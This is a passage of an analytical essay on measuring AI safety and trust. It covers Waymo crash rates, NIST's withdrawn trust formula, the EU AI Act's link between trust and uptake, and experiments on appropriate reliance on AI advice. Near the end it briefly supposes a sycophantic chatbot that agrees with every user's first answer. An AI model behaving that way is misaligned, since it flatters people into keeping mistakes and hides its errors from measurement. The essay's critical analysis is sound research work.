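Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore cannot explain most of the overall reduction.

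Deaths are too rare to compare yet. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate for human drivers at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean three or four deaths over Waymo's total distance. A fleet half as deadly would have about one or two, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. The national rate is also only a rough guide to the rate on city streets. Because it has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately, Waymo includes them with serious injuries.

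### Faults that an average can hide

Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 after minor collisions. Amazon's Zoox agreed to a software recall the same month after a crash in Las Vegas. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites Reuters headlines about both recalls. Minor collisions rarely injure anyone, so a fault that causes them would hardly affect the injury rate.

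Even a dangerous software fault might barely change the average crash rate. If one had caused ten more injury crashes, Waymo's reduction in such crashes compared with human drivers would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. But every car with the same software could repeat the mistake, unlike a human driver's bad habit, which affects one car, so regulators need to examine individual failures even when the average is good. A recall does not show that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers, and it may remove the fault.

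### Miles driven as a safety claim

In a post on 24 September 2026, Waymo compared its 270 million miles to "over 300 human lifetimes of driving" and to more than 110,000 trips along Route 66. These comparisons measure adoption, because they show how much the company has driven. They would also be true of a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers, which would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over that distance.

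Total mileage also can't show that safety is getting worse, because it would keep rising even if a software update doubled the crash rate. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so it drove more than a third of its total in the following six months. Its cumulative crash rate combines those recent miles with earlier ones driven on older software.

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, and more miles make the estimate more precise. Waymo deserves credit for publishing its mileage when its competitors do not. Its post also reports the crash reductions, which are much better evidence than mileage.

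The post claims that "at least 841 people" avoided injury. Waymo justifies "at least" by assuming only one injured person per crash. But the 841 avoided crashes are an estimate, with an interval of roughly 810 to 870 from chance alone. Without the correction for unreported crashes by human drivers, the estimate would be about 510.

### Driver assistance

Waymo's cars need no human supervision on the roads where they operate. Most automation that people can buy is "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, which requires the driver to stay alert and ready to take over. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising such a system can make drivers less attentive, and that many drivers trust it too much.

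High usage would not show that Level 2 systems are safe, because a driver who looks at his phone adds as many miles as one who watches the road, and an attentive driver may prevent crashes that the system would have caused. Because crash counts also depend on how many cars are in use, a high count alone would not show that a system is dangerous. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* notes that Tesla accounts for most Level 2 crash reports, but attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

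From 2019 to 2025, drivers came to trust Level 2 systems, which need supervision, more and consider them safer, while their comfort with fully automated robotaxis fell, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). These results are not evidence that robotaxis are dangerous or that people use Level 2 safely. A regulator who looked for danger wherever trust was lowest would investigate robotaxis first and might overlook inattentive drivers using Level 2.

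## Public policy that treats trust as a route to adoption

Governments that expect AI to save lives or make workers more productive tend to see public distrust, such as Americans' fear of driverless cars, as an obstacle. In their policy documents, they often say that making AI trustworthy leads people to trust it, and that trust leads them to use it. Each claim needs its own evidence. The two are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use the word "trustworthiness" both for an attribute of a system and for people's perception of it, as Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*.

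### NIST's formula for user trust

In March 2021 the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), a draft model of how people come to trust AI. Stanton and Jensen argue that showing a system meets its technical requirements "won't ensure widespread adoption of AI", because users decide for themselves whether to trust it. They hope research on trust will "enable use and acceptance of this promising technology".

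In their model, trust is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the user's general readiness to trust AI, which may depend on personality, culture, age, gender, technical competence and experience. The other is the perceived trustworthiness of the particular system (PST):

PST = UX × Σ *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ / Σ*q* and *s*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ / *r*

The sum covers nine characteristics of a system, such as accuracy, security and privacy.

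| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| UX | How usable the system is | Task times, errors and user satisfaction |
| *q*ᵢ | How much characteristic *i* matters for this task, from 1 to 10 | The user's rating |
| *p*ᵢ | "Pertinence", the share of total importance that goes to *i* | Calculated from the *q* ratings |
| *m*ᵢ | How well the system does on *i*, as a percentage | Technical measurement |
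| *r* | How risky the situation is, from 1 to 10 | The user's perception |
| *s*ᵢ | "Sufficiency", or whether the measured value is good enough given the risk | Calculated from *m*ᵢ and *r* |

Stanton and Jensen illustrate the formula with two invented cases, a doctor using a diagnostic system in a critical care unit and a student using a music recommender. They set the risk at 10 for the doctor and 2 for the student.

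| Characteristic | Importance to doctor | Diagnostic system | Importance to student | Music recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
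| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |

The student's importance ratings add up to 44, so accuracy has a pertinence of 9/44, or 0.205. Its sufficiency is 0.90/2, or 0.45. Accuracy therefore contributes 0.205 × 0.45 = 0.092 to the student's total. For the doctor, the same 90% accuracy contributes only 9/65 × 0.90/10 = 0.012. (The draft gives 0.011 because of a slip in the division.)

The draft's calculation stops at accuracy. Adding up all nine characteristics gives 0.288 for the music recommender and 0.074 for the diagnostic system, before multiplying by UX. The diagnostic system scores about a quarter as high, even though it equals or beats the music recommender on every measured characteristic. Some of this difference is sensible, since a doctor should demand more of a system than a student choosing songs. But dividing by risk also caps the score. At a risk of 10, a flawless diagnostic system would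 score 0.1, less than a music recommender rated 21% on every characteristic.

The score can also rise without any change in the system. If the doctor came to see the risk as 5 instead of 10, the diagnostic system's score would double. If she cut the importance she gives accountability from 10 to 1, the score would rise from 0.074 to 0.085, because accountability is where the system does worst. Only *m*, and to some extent UX, depends on how the system performs. Even *m* affects trust only if the user knows the measured value, and Stanton and Jensen accept that a system's actual trustworthiness matters in their model only as far as the user perceives it.

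This is reasonable in a model of perception, because people's trust does change when their view of the risk changes. Stanton and Jensen clearly distinguish that trust from technical trustworthiness, which they leave to other work at NIST. They call the equation illustrative, as NIST does on its project page, and list how to rate risk among the open questions. The danger is that somebody might treat a higher score as the goal, since reassuring the doctor may be easier than making the system accountable.

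Their own review of the research contains a reason not to do that. In a well-known task, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6, guess the rule and propose other sequences to test their guess. Most people guess "add two" and test only sequences that fit it, so they never discover that the rule allows any increasing numbers. People with little general trust, or whom researchers had made distrustful, more often tried sequences that broke the rule they had guessed. A distrustful doctor might likewise be more likely to look for the case in which the diagnosis is wrong.

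### Criticism and withdrawal of the draft

Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, argues in *Standard Evasions*, published in Real Life, that the draft measures whether people trust AI without asking whether the systems deserve trust. In Keyes's view, this makes mistrust a problem with users' perceptions, and a developer needs to change the algorithm only if that would change how users see it. Keyes also objects to treating use as a sign of trust, because a worker may be "not trusting but trapped" when an employer installs tracking software.

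Keyes has some grounds for that objection. Stanton and Jensen write in the draft's abstract that people's reliance on voice assistants implies that they consider the assistants trustworthy to some degree. But Keyes is less fair in suggesting that NIST ignored whether systems deserve trust, since the draft was part of a programme that also covered technical trustworthiness.

Keyes's most original point is that people can trust a system's abilities without trusting the company behind it. Keyes and two colleagues interviewed trans people about voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. The interviewees believed the assistants could do what they asked, but distrusted Amazon's and Apple's reasons for collecting their data. For them, a more reliable assistant could be more harmful. Privacy and accountability are among NIST's nine characteristics, but nothing in the formula represents the company's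 intentions. This omission is surprising because Stanton and Jensen build on the 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues, in which trust depends on the other party's benevolence and integrity as well as its ability.

NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023 without giving a reason in the notice. Later that month it published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework has no equation for users' trust. It defines trustworthy AI by whether the system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed.

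However, NIST's list of properties doesn't give a number for how much of each is enough, though it is a better definition than the formula it replaced, which produced a number for the wrong purpose. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) argues that NIST's risk management frameworks disavow concrete metrics and outcomes and ask for voluntary participation instead of setting stable requirements. If Choi is right, a company could follow the framework conscientiously and still sell a diagnostic tool that is wrong one time in five.

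### How the EU linked trust to uptake

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines defining trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The group listed seven requirements, none of which is that the public trust the system: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

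The Commission connected trustworthiness to adoption in a White Paper the following year, which called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", according to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023). The White Paper proposed an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to take up AI applications.

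The AI Act, which followed in 2024, kept this aim. According to the European Commission's *Article 1*, the law's purpose includes promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Read literally, this means uptake of trustworthy AI only, so a rise in the number of companies using AI would not show that the law had achieved its purpose unless somebody also checked which of their systems were trustworthy.

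Other official descriptions are less careful. According to Better Internet for Kids, an EU website, the Act and related measures "guarantee the safety and fundamental rights" of people and businesses and also strengthen uptake and investment. A law can require safety and punish companies that neglect it, but it can't guarantee that a system is safe.

### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act reduced trustworthiness to the acceptability of risk. They were mainly interested in AI in public services. The proposal banned some uses of AI as unacceptably risky. It allowed "high-risk" uses if the system passed a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, and if the remaining risks were acceptable. A system that met these conditions could then count as trustworthy.

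Acceptability in this sense is a judgement about how much danger to allow, which differs from the acceptance that pollsters measure. Laux and colleagues mainly ask who makes that judgement. Under the proposal it was mostly the developers, who want to sell the system, and many of them could choose whether to involve an outside assessor. Those assessors would charge fees and compete for customers, so they too might be lenient. The citizens whose benefits or court cases depended on the system had no defined role.

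Laux and colleagues also object to sharply dividing systems into trustworthy and untrustworthy before they go on sale. In their view, a system and the institution using it stay trustworthy only through continued checks, communication and accountability. They warn that a legal label of "trustworthy" blurs the difference between a standard that systems ought to meet and how much people trust them.

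Defenders of the Act can reply that its duties concern systems, not public opinion. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use and protect the system against attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. A provider could meet or fail these duties regardless of how many customers said they trusted its system.

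Other scholars read the Act similarly. According to *Beyond trustworthy AI*, the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, describe the Act's requirements as legal proxies for trustworthiness, meant to assure people that using a system will not harm their health, safety or rights. They treat trustworthiness as a concern of the whole regulatory system, where users, companies and authorities all have a role. On this reading, citizens don't have to assess a hospital's software themselves as long as the inspection regime works.

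The reply largely answers the charge that the Act mistakes popularity for safety, but it is weaker on the question of who decides. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a number, so somebody has to choose one for each kind of system. If developers choose a low one and no inspector objects, a system can satisfy the legal proxy without deserving much trust. The final Act gives affected people more of a role than the proposal did. They can complain to a regulator, and in some cases they have a right to an explanation of a decision about them.

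Many of the duties are also not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, and the law will not take full effect until 2028, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the requirements excessive and complains that the changes mainly gave Brussels more time. Companies can adopt AI before the law requires checks on whether it is trustworthy, so those checks cannot explain high uptake in 2026.

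### What governments count

Adoption has also become a target in its own right. Under its Digital Decade programme, the EU wants at least 75% of its companies to use cloud computing, big-data analysis or AI by 2030. The target doesn't measure errors or harm, so a company whose hiring software rejects good applicants counts towards it just as much as one whose software works.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists distrust or lack of understanding of the technology among the reasons that fields such as healthcare adopt AI slowly. It proposes remedies including places where companies can test AI under lighter rules and national standards for particular industries. It also calls for measuring how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks, which is more informative than counting users but would miss harm unless researchers also counted faulty work. The plan covers evaluating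 AI systems and responding to AI incidents in separate sections, so the government could collect evidence of harm without comparing it with the adoption figures.

NIST (2026) comes closer to joining the two in a report on how to evaluate AI standards. As quoted in GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, the goals of such standards are to "promote innovation and competition, minimize harm, and promote public trust". Treating harm and trust as separate goals is an improvement, because an evaluator could then notice a standard that raised trust without reducing harm. But the report only sketches a possible method of evaluation and doesn't provide a running count of errors. Much of its concern with adoption is also about whether companies adopt the standards rather than whether people adopt AI, and a company can fully comply with a documentation standard even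 if the system it documents is bad.

The AI Act may eventually provide better records than any of these documents. Once the relevant duties apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. Dividing the number of incidents by adoption figures would then give an incident rate, just as dividing Waymo's crashes by its mileage gives a crash rate.

### The evidence for each link

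There is reasonable evidence that trust helps adoption where people have a choice. Stanton and Jensen cite early experiments in which operators who trusted an automated system more also relied on it more. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, people who trusted AI more used it more, though use rose over two years while trust fell. Laux and colleagues describe an experiment by Yalcin and colleagues in which Americans trusted algorithmic judges less than human ones and were less willing to bring a case before them, even though they recognised that the algorithm might be quicker and cheaper. The experiment varied the kind of judge rather than trust itself, so it doesn't prove that distrust caused the reluctance. Laux and colleagues also review a survey by Zhang and Dafoe, in which Americans' trust in the organisations that develop and manage AI did not predict whether they supported developing it.

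Evidence that trustworthiness earns trust is more mixed. When researchers showed people chatbots that were obviously good or bad, people trusted the good ones more, but most Americans remain wary of driverless cars despite Waymo's safety record. Honest disclosure can even reduce trust. Laux and colleagues recount that the UK began publishing annual reports on animal experiments to make science more trustworthy, but the reports seemingly only increased mistrust. None of the 33 empirical studies in their review had participants from the EU, so the Commission had little direct evidence that its law would raise Europeans' trust.

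Trust can also rise for reasons that have little to do with trustworthiness. In a Japanese study by Aoki, also in their review, more people preferred a nursing-care plan made with AI if they learned that a human was still involved in the decision. That is sensible if the human catches mistakes, but Laux and colleagues point out that a developer could gain the same trust by installing an overseer who changes almost nothing. The insurance company's handlers who approve every recommendation would be overseers of this kind. As O'Neill argued, the aim should be well-placed trust, and measuring only the amount of trust doesn't show whether a policy has achieved that.

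The remaining claim, that adoption shows trustworthiness, has the least support. Few officials state it outright, but it is easy to assume when a government promises trustworthy AI and then reports how many companies use AI. It doesn't follow from the other two claims even if both are true. Suppose 40 of 100 AI products are trustworthy, and that buyers adopt 32 of those 40 and 36 of the other 60. Buyers favor trustworthy products, adopting 80% of them and 60% of the rest, but only 32 of the 68 adopted products, or 47%, are trustworthy. Knowing that a product has been adopted raises the chance that it is trustworthy from 40% to 47%, which is hardly enough to rely on in a hospital. Adoption is even weaker evidence in public services, where, as Laux and colleagues note, citizens often have to use what the state provides.

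## Measures that count right and wrong reliance

Suppose two AI systems each give advice on 100 yes-or-no questions. System A is right 90 times and System B is right 60 times. Users accept 80% of the advice from each system, and because they can't tell right advice from wrong, they accept both kinds at that same rate.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 | 48 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 | 32 |
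| Right advice rejected | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 2 | 8 |
| Correct final answers | 74 | 56 |

The two systems have the same acceptance rate and the same adoption, since people use both for every question. But System B's users accept four times as many wrong answers. Login counts and approval logs wouldn't show this difference, so somebody has to check the advice against the right answers to find it.

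The number of accepted errors depends on how often the system is wrong and how well people notice. If System B's users recognised all 60 right answers, they could accept 80% of the advice and follow 20 wrong answers instead of 32. Researchers can separate the users' contribution from the system's by recording what people thought before they saw the advice.

### Answering before and after the advice

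In this kind of experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Psychologists first used the procedure to study advice between people. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses it to measure reliance on AI, because a final answer by itself doesn't show how the advice affected it. If a doctor with an AI assistant misses a cancer, the AI's advice may have led her to abandon a correct diagnosis, or she might have missed it without the AI.

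Their measure consists of two ratios:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice / times the person started wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer / times the person started right and the advice was wrong

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would always know when to follow the AI's advice. The ratios leave out cases in which the advice matches the person's first answer, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

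In an invented example, two claims handlers, Ann and Ben, each decide whether the same 100 insurance claims are valid. The AI tool gives the correct answer for 80 of the claims, and each handler gives the correct answer for 70 before seeing its advice. Neither handler changes an answer that matches the tool's.

| First answer | Advice | Claims | Ann switches | Ben switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
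| Right | Right | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 1 | 8 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports the two ratios alongside two simpler measures. The agreement rate is the share of all final answers that match the AI's answer, and the switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

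| Measure | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 85/100 = 85% | 85/100 = 85% |
| Switching rate | 15/30 = 50% | 15/30 = 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 14/20 = 70% | 7/20 = 35% |
| Relative self-reliance | 9/10 = 90% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Correct final answers | 83 | 69 |

The handlers have the same agreement and switching rates, yet Ann ends up more accurate than either she or the tool would be alone, while Ben would have done slightly better without it. Researchers have sometimes made the same mistake as companies that infer trust from logs. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Lai and Tan measured trust in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews by how often people accepted the AI's recommendations.

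Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Ann passes this test. She overrules the tool correctly nine times and wrongly six times, so she ends up three answers ahead of it. She also switches to a right answer 14 times and to a wrong one once, so she ends up 13 ahead of her own first attempt.

A low score for relative self-reliance can mean that the user was careless, or that nothing in the advice showed it was wrong. If people can't detect any pattern in a system's errors, they do best by always following whichever is more accurate, the system or their own judgment. A handler who sensibly followed a more accurate tool every time would therefore score zero.

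### Trust ratings and performance

Researchers can use these measures to check whether people make better use of the systems they trust more. An early test showed that they don't always. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI, set to be right 75% of the time, recommended an answer.

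The researchers compared two ways of explaining the recommendation. One showed four photographs of plates that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Each of the 65 participants saw both.

| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

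People trusted the AI more when it explained its answers with a list of ingredients than with photographs of similar plates, but they caught fewer of its mistakes. The photographs may have made some errors easier to see. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four photographs of "similar" plates revealed the mistake. A developer choosing by trust score would have picked the ingredient list, with which people missed more errors.

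The trust ratings weren't always misleading. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures* also reports that people who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw none (3.56 against 3.17) and answered more questions correctly (74% against 68%). Since higher trust came with worse performance in the other comparison, a developer who had only the trust scores could not have known whether performance was better or worse.

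The ratings also depended on the task. In another experiment, 183 people saw the same kinds of explanation but had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. They trusted the AI more with the photographs, the reverse of the result above. This difference matters because researchers often test explanations with prediction tasks, which force people to study the explanation closely, while someone making a decision may only glance at it.

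Schemmer and colleagues tested their two ratios on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews before and after seeing the AI's advice, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Relative AI reliance | 30% | 39% |
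| Relative self-reliance | 72% | 69% |

Highlighting made people more willing to switch to correct advice, though the result is borderline (*p* = 0.05). The small fall in self-reliance could easily be due to chance. Trust scores barely differed, so a trust survey alone would not have shown the improvement.

In the experiment, people with higher trust scores followed more of the AI's right advice (higher relative AI reliance) and more of its wrong advice (lower relative self-reliance). Both relationships were weak, with standardised coefficients of .06 and −.05. Participants rated their trust after the task, so following the AI may have led them to say they trusted it, rather than the other way round. But the pattern is what one would expect if trust makes people more willing to follow advice without helping them judge it.

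Trust can also fall without much effect on behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that helps researchers compare a language model's claims with evidence from scholarly papers. When participants used the interface, their trust in the model fell by a little under half a standard deviation, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. The experiment had only 26 participants, so it could have missed a modest change in reliance.

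### Experiments with language models

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.1 advise 240 people on whether used cars were overpriced. The model judged each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. Three car experts had already decided the right answers. Each participant judged 16 cars, and the researchers chose the listings so that the model's overall verdict was right for exactly 75% of them.

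Four groups saw different amounts of information. The table shows how often each group followed right and wrong advice. Some of the rates were calculated from the published shares of all decisions.

| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| Overall verdict and the two separate ones | 72% | 64% | 63% |
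| Overall verdict with an explanation | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| All three verdicts with explanations | 77% | 65% | 67% |

Total acceptance rose from 65% with the simplest display to 74% with the fullest. Decisions also improved, because people followed the model more often and it was usually right. People did not get better at telling its good advice from its bad. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, more than any of the four groups averaged.

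Per 100 cars, people with the fullest display followed about seven more pieces of right advice and two more pieces of wrong advice. That is a net benefit if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The display would do more harm than good if following wrong advice were more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting right advice. The increase in wrong advice followed is uncertain, because the differences between the four groups on wrong advice were not statistically significant overall.

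People were more persuaded when the separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed. The researchers had made sure the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement didn't indicate that the model was more likely to be right. In ordinary use, agreement might be a sensible clue, so the participants weren't necessarily foolish to be persuaded by it.

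Participants in this experiment saw the advice before they gave any answer, so the two ratios can't be calculated. Some who followed a wrong verdict might have reached the same conclusion alone. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) did collect first answers. In that study, 400 people were given two logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. After answering, they saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. They earned a bonus for correct answers at both stages.

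Bo and colleagues tested three ways to discourage overreliance: a warning to check the answer, highlighting of words the model was unsure of, and advice that left the user to work out the answer. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally made people reject good advice too. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Participants also tended to gain more confidence when they chose wrongly whether to rely on the model.

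These results are roughly the reverse of those of Mishra and colleagues. Fuller displays made people follow more advice, both right and wrong, and warnings made them follow less of both. A company that measured only how often people accepted wrong advice would call the warnings a success and miss that people also followed less of the right advice. One that measured only total acceptance would prefer the fuller displays and miss that people also followed more wrong advice.

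Some additions to an answer may help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations increased reliance on a language model's right and wrong answers alike. Cited sources and inconsistencies within wrong explanations were both associated with less overreliance. A company can add sources to an answer, but it can hardly rely on wrong explanations being inconsistent.

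### Disagreement about what to count

Researchers do not yet agree on which cases count as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. They found three views:

- The traditional view, in 10 studies, compares the advice with the final answer. Anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has overrelied, whatever they thought at first.
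- The appropriateness view, in another 10, is that of Schemmer and colleagues and leaves out cases in which the AI confirmed the first answer.
- The dominance view, in two, asks whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful, and includes the confirmed answers.

The choice can change the result so much that a reader comparing papers might mistake one person's results for those of different people. Ann received wrong advice on 20 claims. Her final answer was wrong on 11 of them, so on the traditional view her overreliance rate is 55%. But she had been wrong from the start on 10 of those 11. The appropriateness view counts only the 10 claims she had right at first. She gave in to the wrong advice on one of them, a rate of 10%. The review's appendix divides that one case by all 30 initial disagreements, which gives 3%.

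Leaving out confirmed answers makes it clearer whether the AI changed somebody's mind, but it misses the harm a sycophantic chatbot does. If a chatbot agreed with every first answer, there would be no disagreements to score, and neither ratio could be calculated. Under the dominance view, the confirmed mistakes would at least count as "detrimental reliance". Researchers could also measure how much the confirmation mattered by asking people how sure they were before and after it.

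Raees and Papangelis list seven studies in which attempts to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Second opinions helped, as did "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before they can accept the advice. Showing the AI's uncertainty made no difference. These counts give a small experiment the same weight as a large one, and several approaches appear in only one or two studies.

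Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly people recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. Professionals might catch more errors because they know the subject, or fewer because they are busy and have seen the tool get many routine cases right. The evidence in the review cannot settle which is more likely, and the answer matters to any hospital or insurer applying the findings to its own staff.

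### Cases the method cannot score

Someone has to know the right answer before they can score a person's reliance. That is easy for an admission test and possible for used cars if experts are hired. It is much harder for the questions people often ask chatbots. A question about a family quarrel may have no agreed answer, and a long reply about a symptom may be right in four sentences and wrong in the fifth. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as difficult to define and score from behaviour when people seek health information, so it examines trust alongside people's confidence that they can judge when to rely on a language model.

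People's confidence in their own AI literacy is useful to know about, but it can't replace a test. Verí combined three comparisons between people's ratings of their own AI literacy and their scores on objective tests. The average correlation was only .055, with an interval from −.047 to .156. All three comparisons came from one research programme, so the correlation may differ elsewhere.

Chat logs record what a user types next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they miss most of the user's later decisions. A woman who thanks a chatbot for advice about a rash may then ignore the advice and see a doctor. A company would need to follow up with users or run an experiment to find out what they did.

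The method also suits short tasks with a clear moment of decision. The participants who judged used cars took a median of 17 minutes, including the questionnaires. A programmer who supervises a coding agent for an afternoon makes many linked choices, such as what access to give it, when to interrupt it, and whether to undo its work. Verí found no validated test that covers this whole job. Raees and Papangelis also note in their review that few studies follow people's reliance over time.

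Asking participants to answer before they see the advice also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may become attached to their first answer, which could explain why their participants so rarely switched to correct advice. Bo and colleagues defend the procedure on the grounds that people hired online have little reason to think hard about a question, and showing them the advice immediately could make them rely on it more than real users do. Which design is more realistic probably depends on the product. A student who checks her homework with a chatbot has already answered, but a claims handler may see the recommendation as soon as he opens the file.

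These experiments are unlikely to capture rare, severe failures. If a system gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, an experiment in which 200 people see 16 ordinary answers each has nearly a three-in-four chance of including none. Researchers can deliberately include more errors, as Schemmer and colleagues did. Their AI was 86% accurate on hotel reviews in general, but they selected reviews so that half the advice was wrong. This gave them enough errors to study, but it made the AI look much worse than it was. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 50% of the time in the experiment, compared with about 86% outside it. People may also be more alert when errors are common than when they see one a year.

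The ratios also treat all errors alike. A handler who overrules the tool on nine small mistakes but accepts one ruinous payment scores 90% for relative self-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* scores decisions by their payoff, which could give that payment its proper weight if someone can put a value on each kind of error.

### Evidence about the system

A bad system can have a good reliance score. Suppose users start with the right answer on every question for which the advice is wrong. One system makes 20 obvious errors in 100 answers and users resist 15 of them, so relative self-reliance is 75%. Another makes four subtle errors in 100 answers and users resist one, so relative self-reliance is 25%. Yet users accept five errors from the first system and only three from the second. A developer could raise the score by making a system's errors more obvious.

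Accepted errors depend on the system and its users together:

wrong advice accepted = number of cases × share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice that people follow

A reliance experiment estimates only the last of these terms. The insurance company would also need its tool's error rate on a representative sample of real claims, because experiments often use an artificial mix of right and wrong advice. If handlers followed 40% of wrong advice in a test where half the advice was wrong, they would accept 20 errors per 100 claims. At the tool's actual error rate of 20%, they would accept eight, assuming they still followed 40% of wrong advice.

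The auditor should report the error rate for each important type of claim, not just the average, along with how much the errors cost and who bears the cost. The company also needs to know how accurately its handlers work without the tool. It would have to use stress tests and records of past incidents to find failures too rare to appear in a sample. Security needs separate tests, since a handler who is good at spotting honest mistakes may miss a forged document designed to fool both her and the tool.

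All of this evidence can go out of date when the developer changes the model. After a major update, the company would need to remeasure both the tool's error rate and how often its handlers follow wrong advice.
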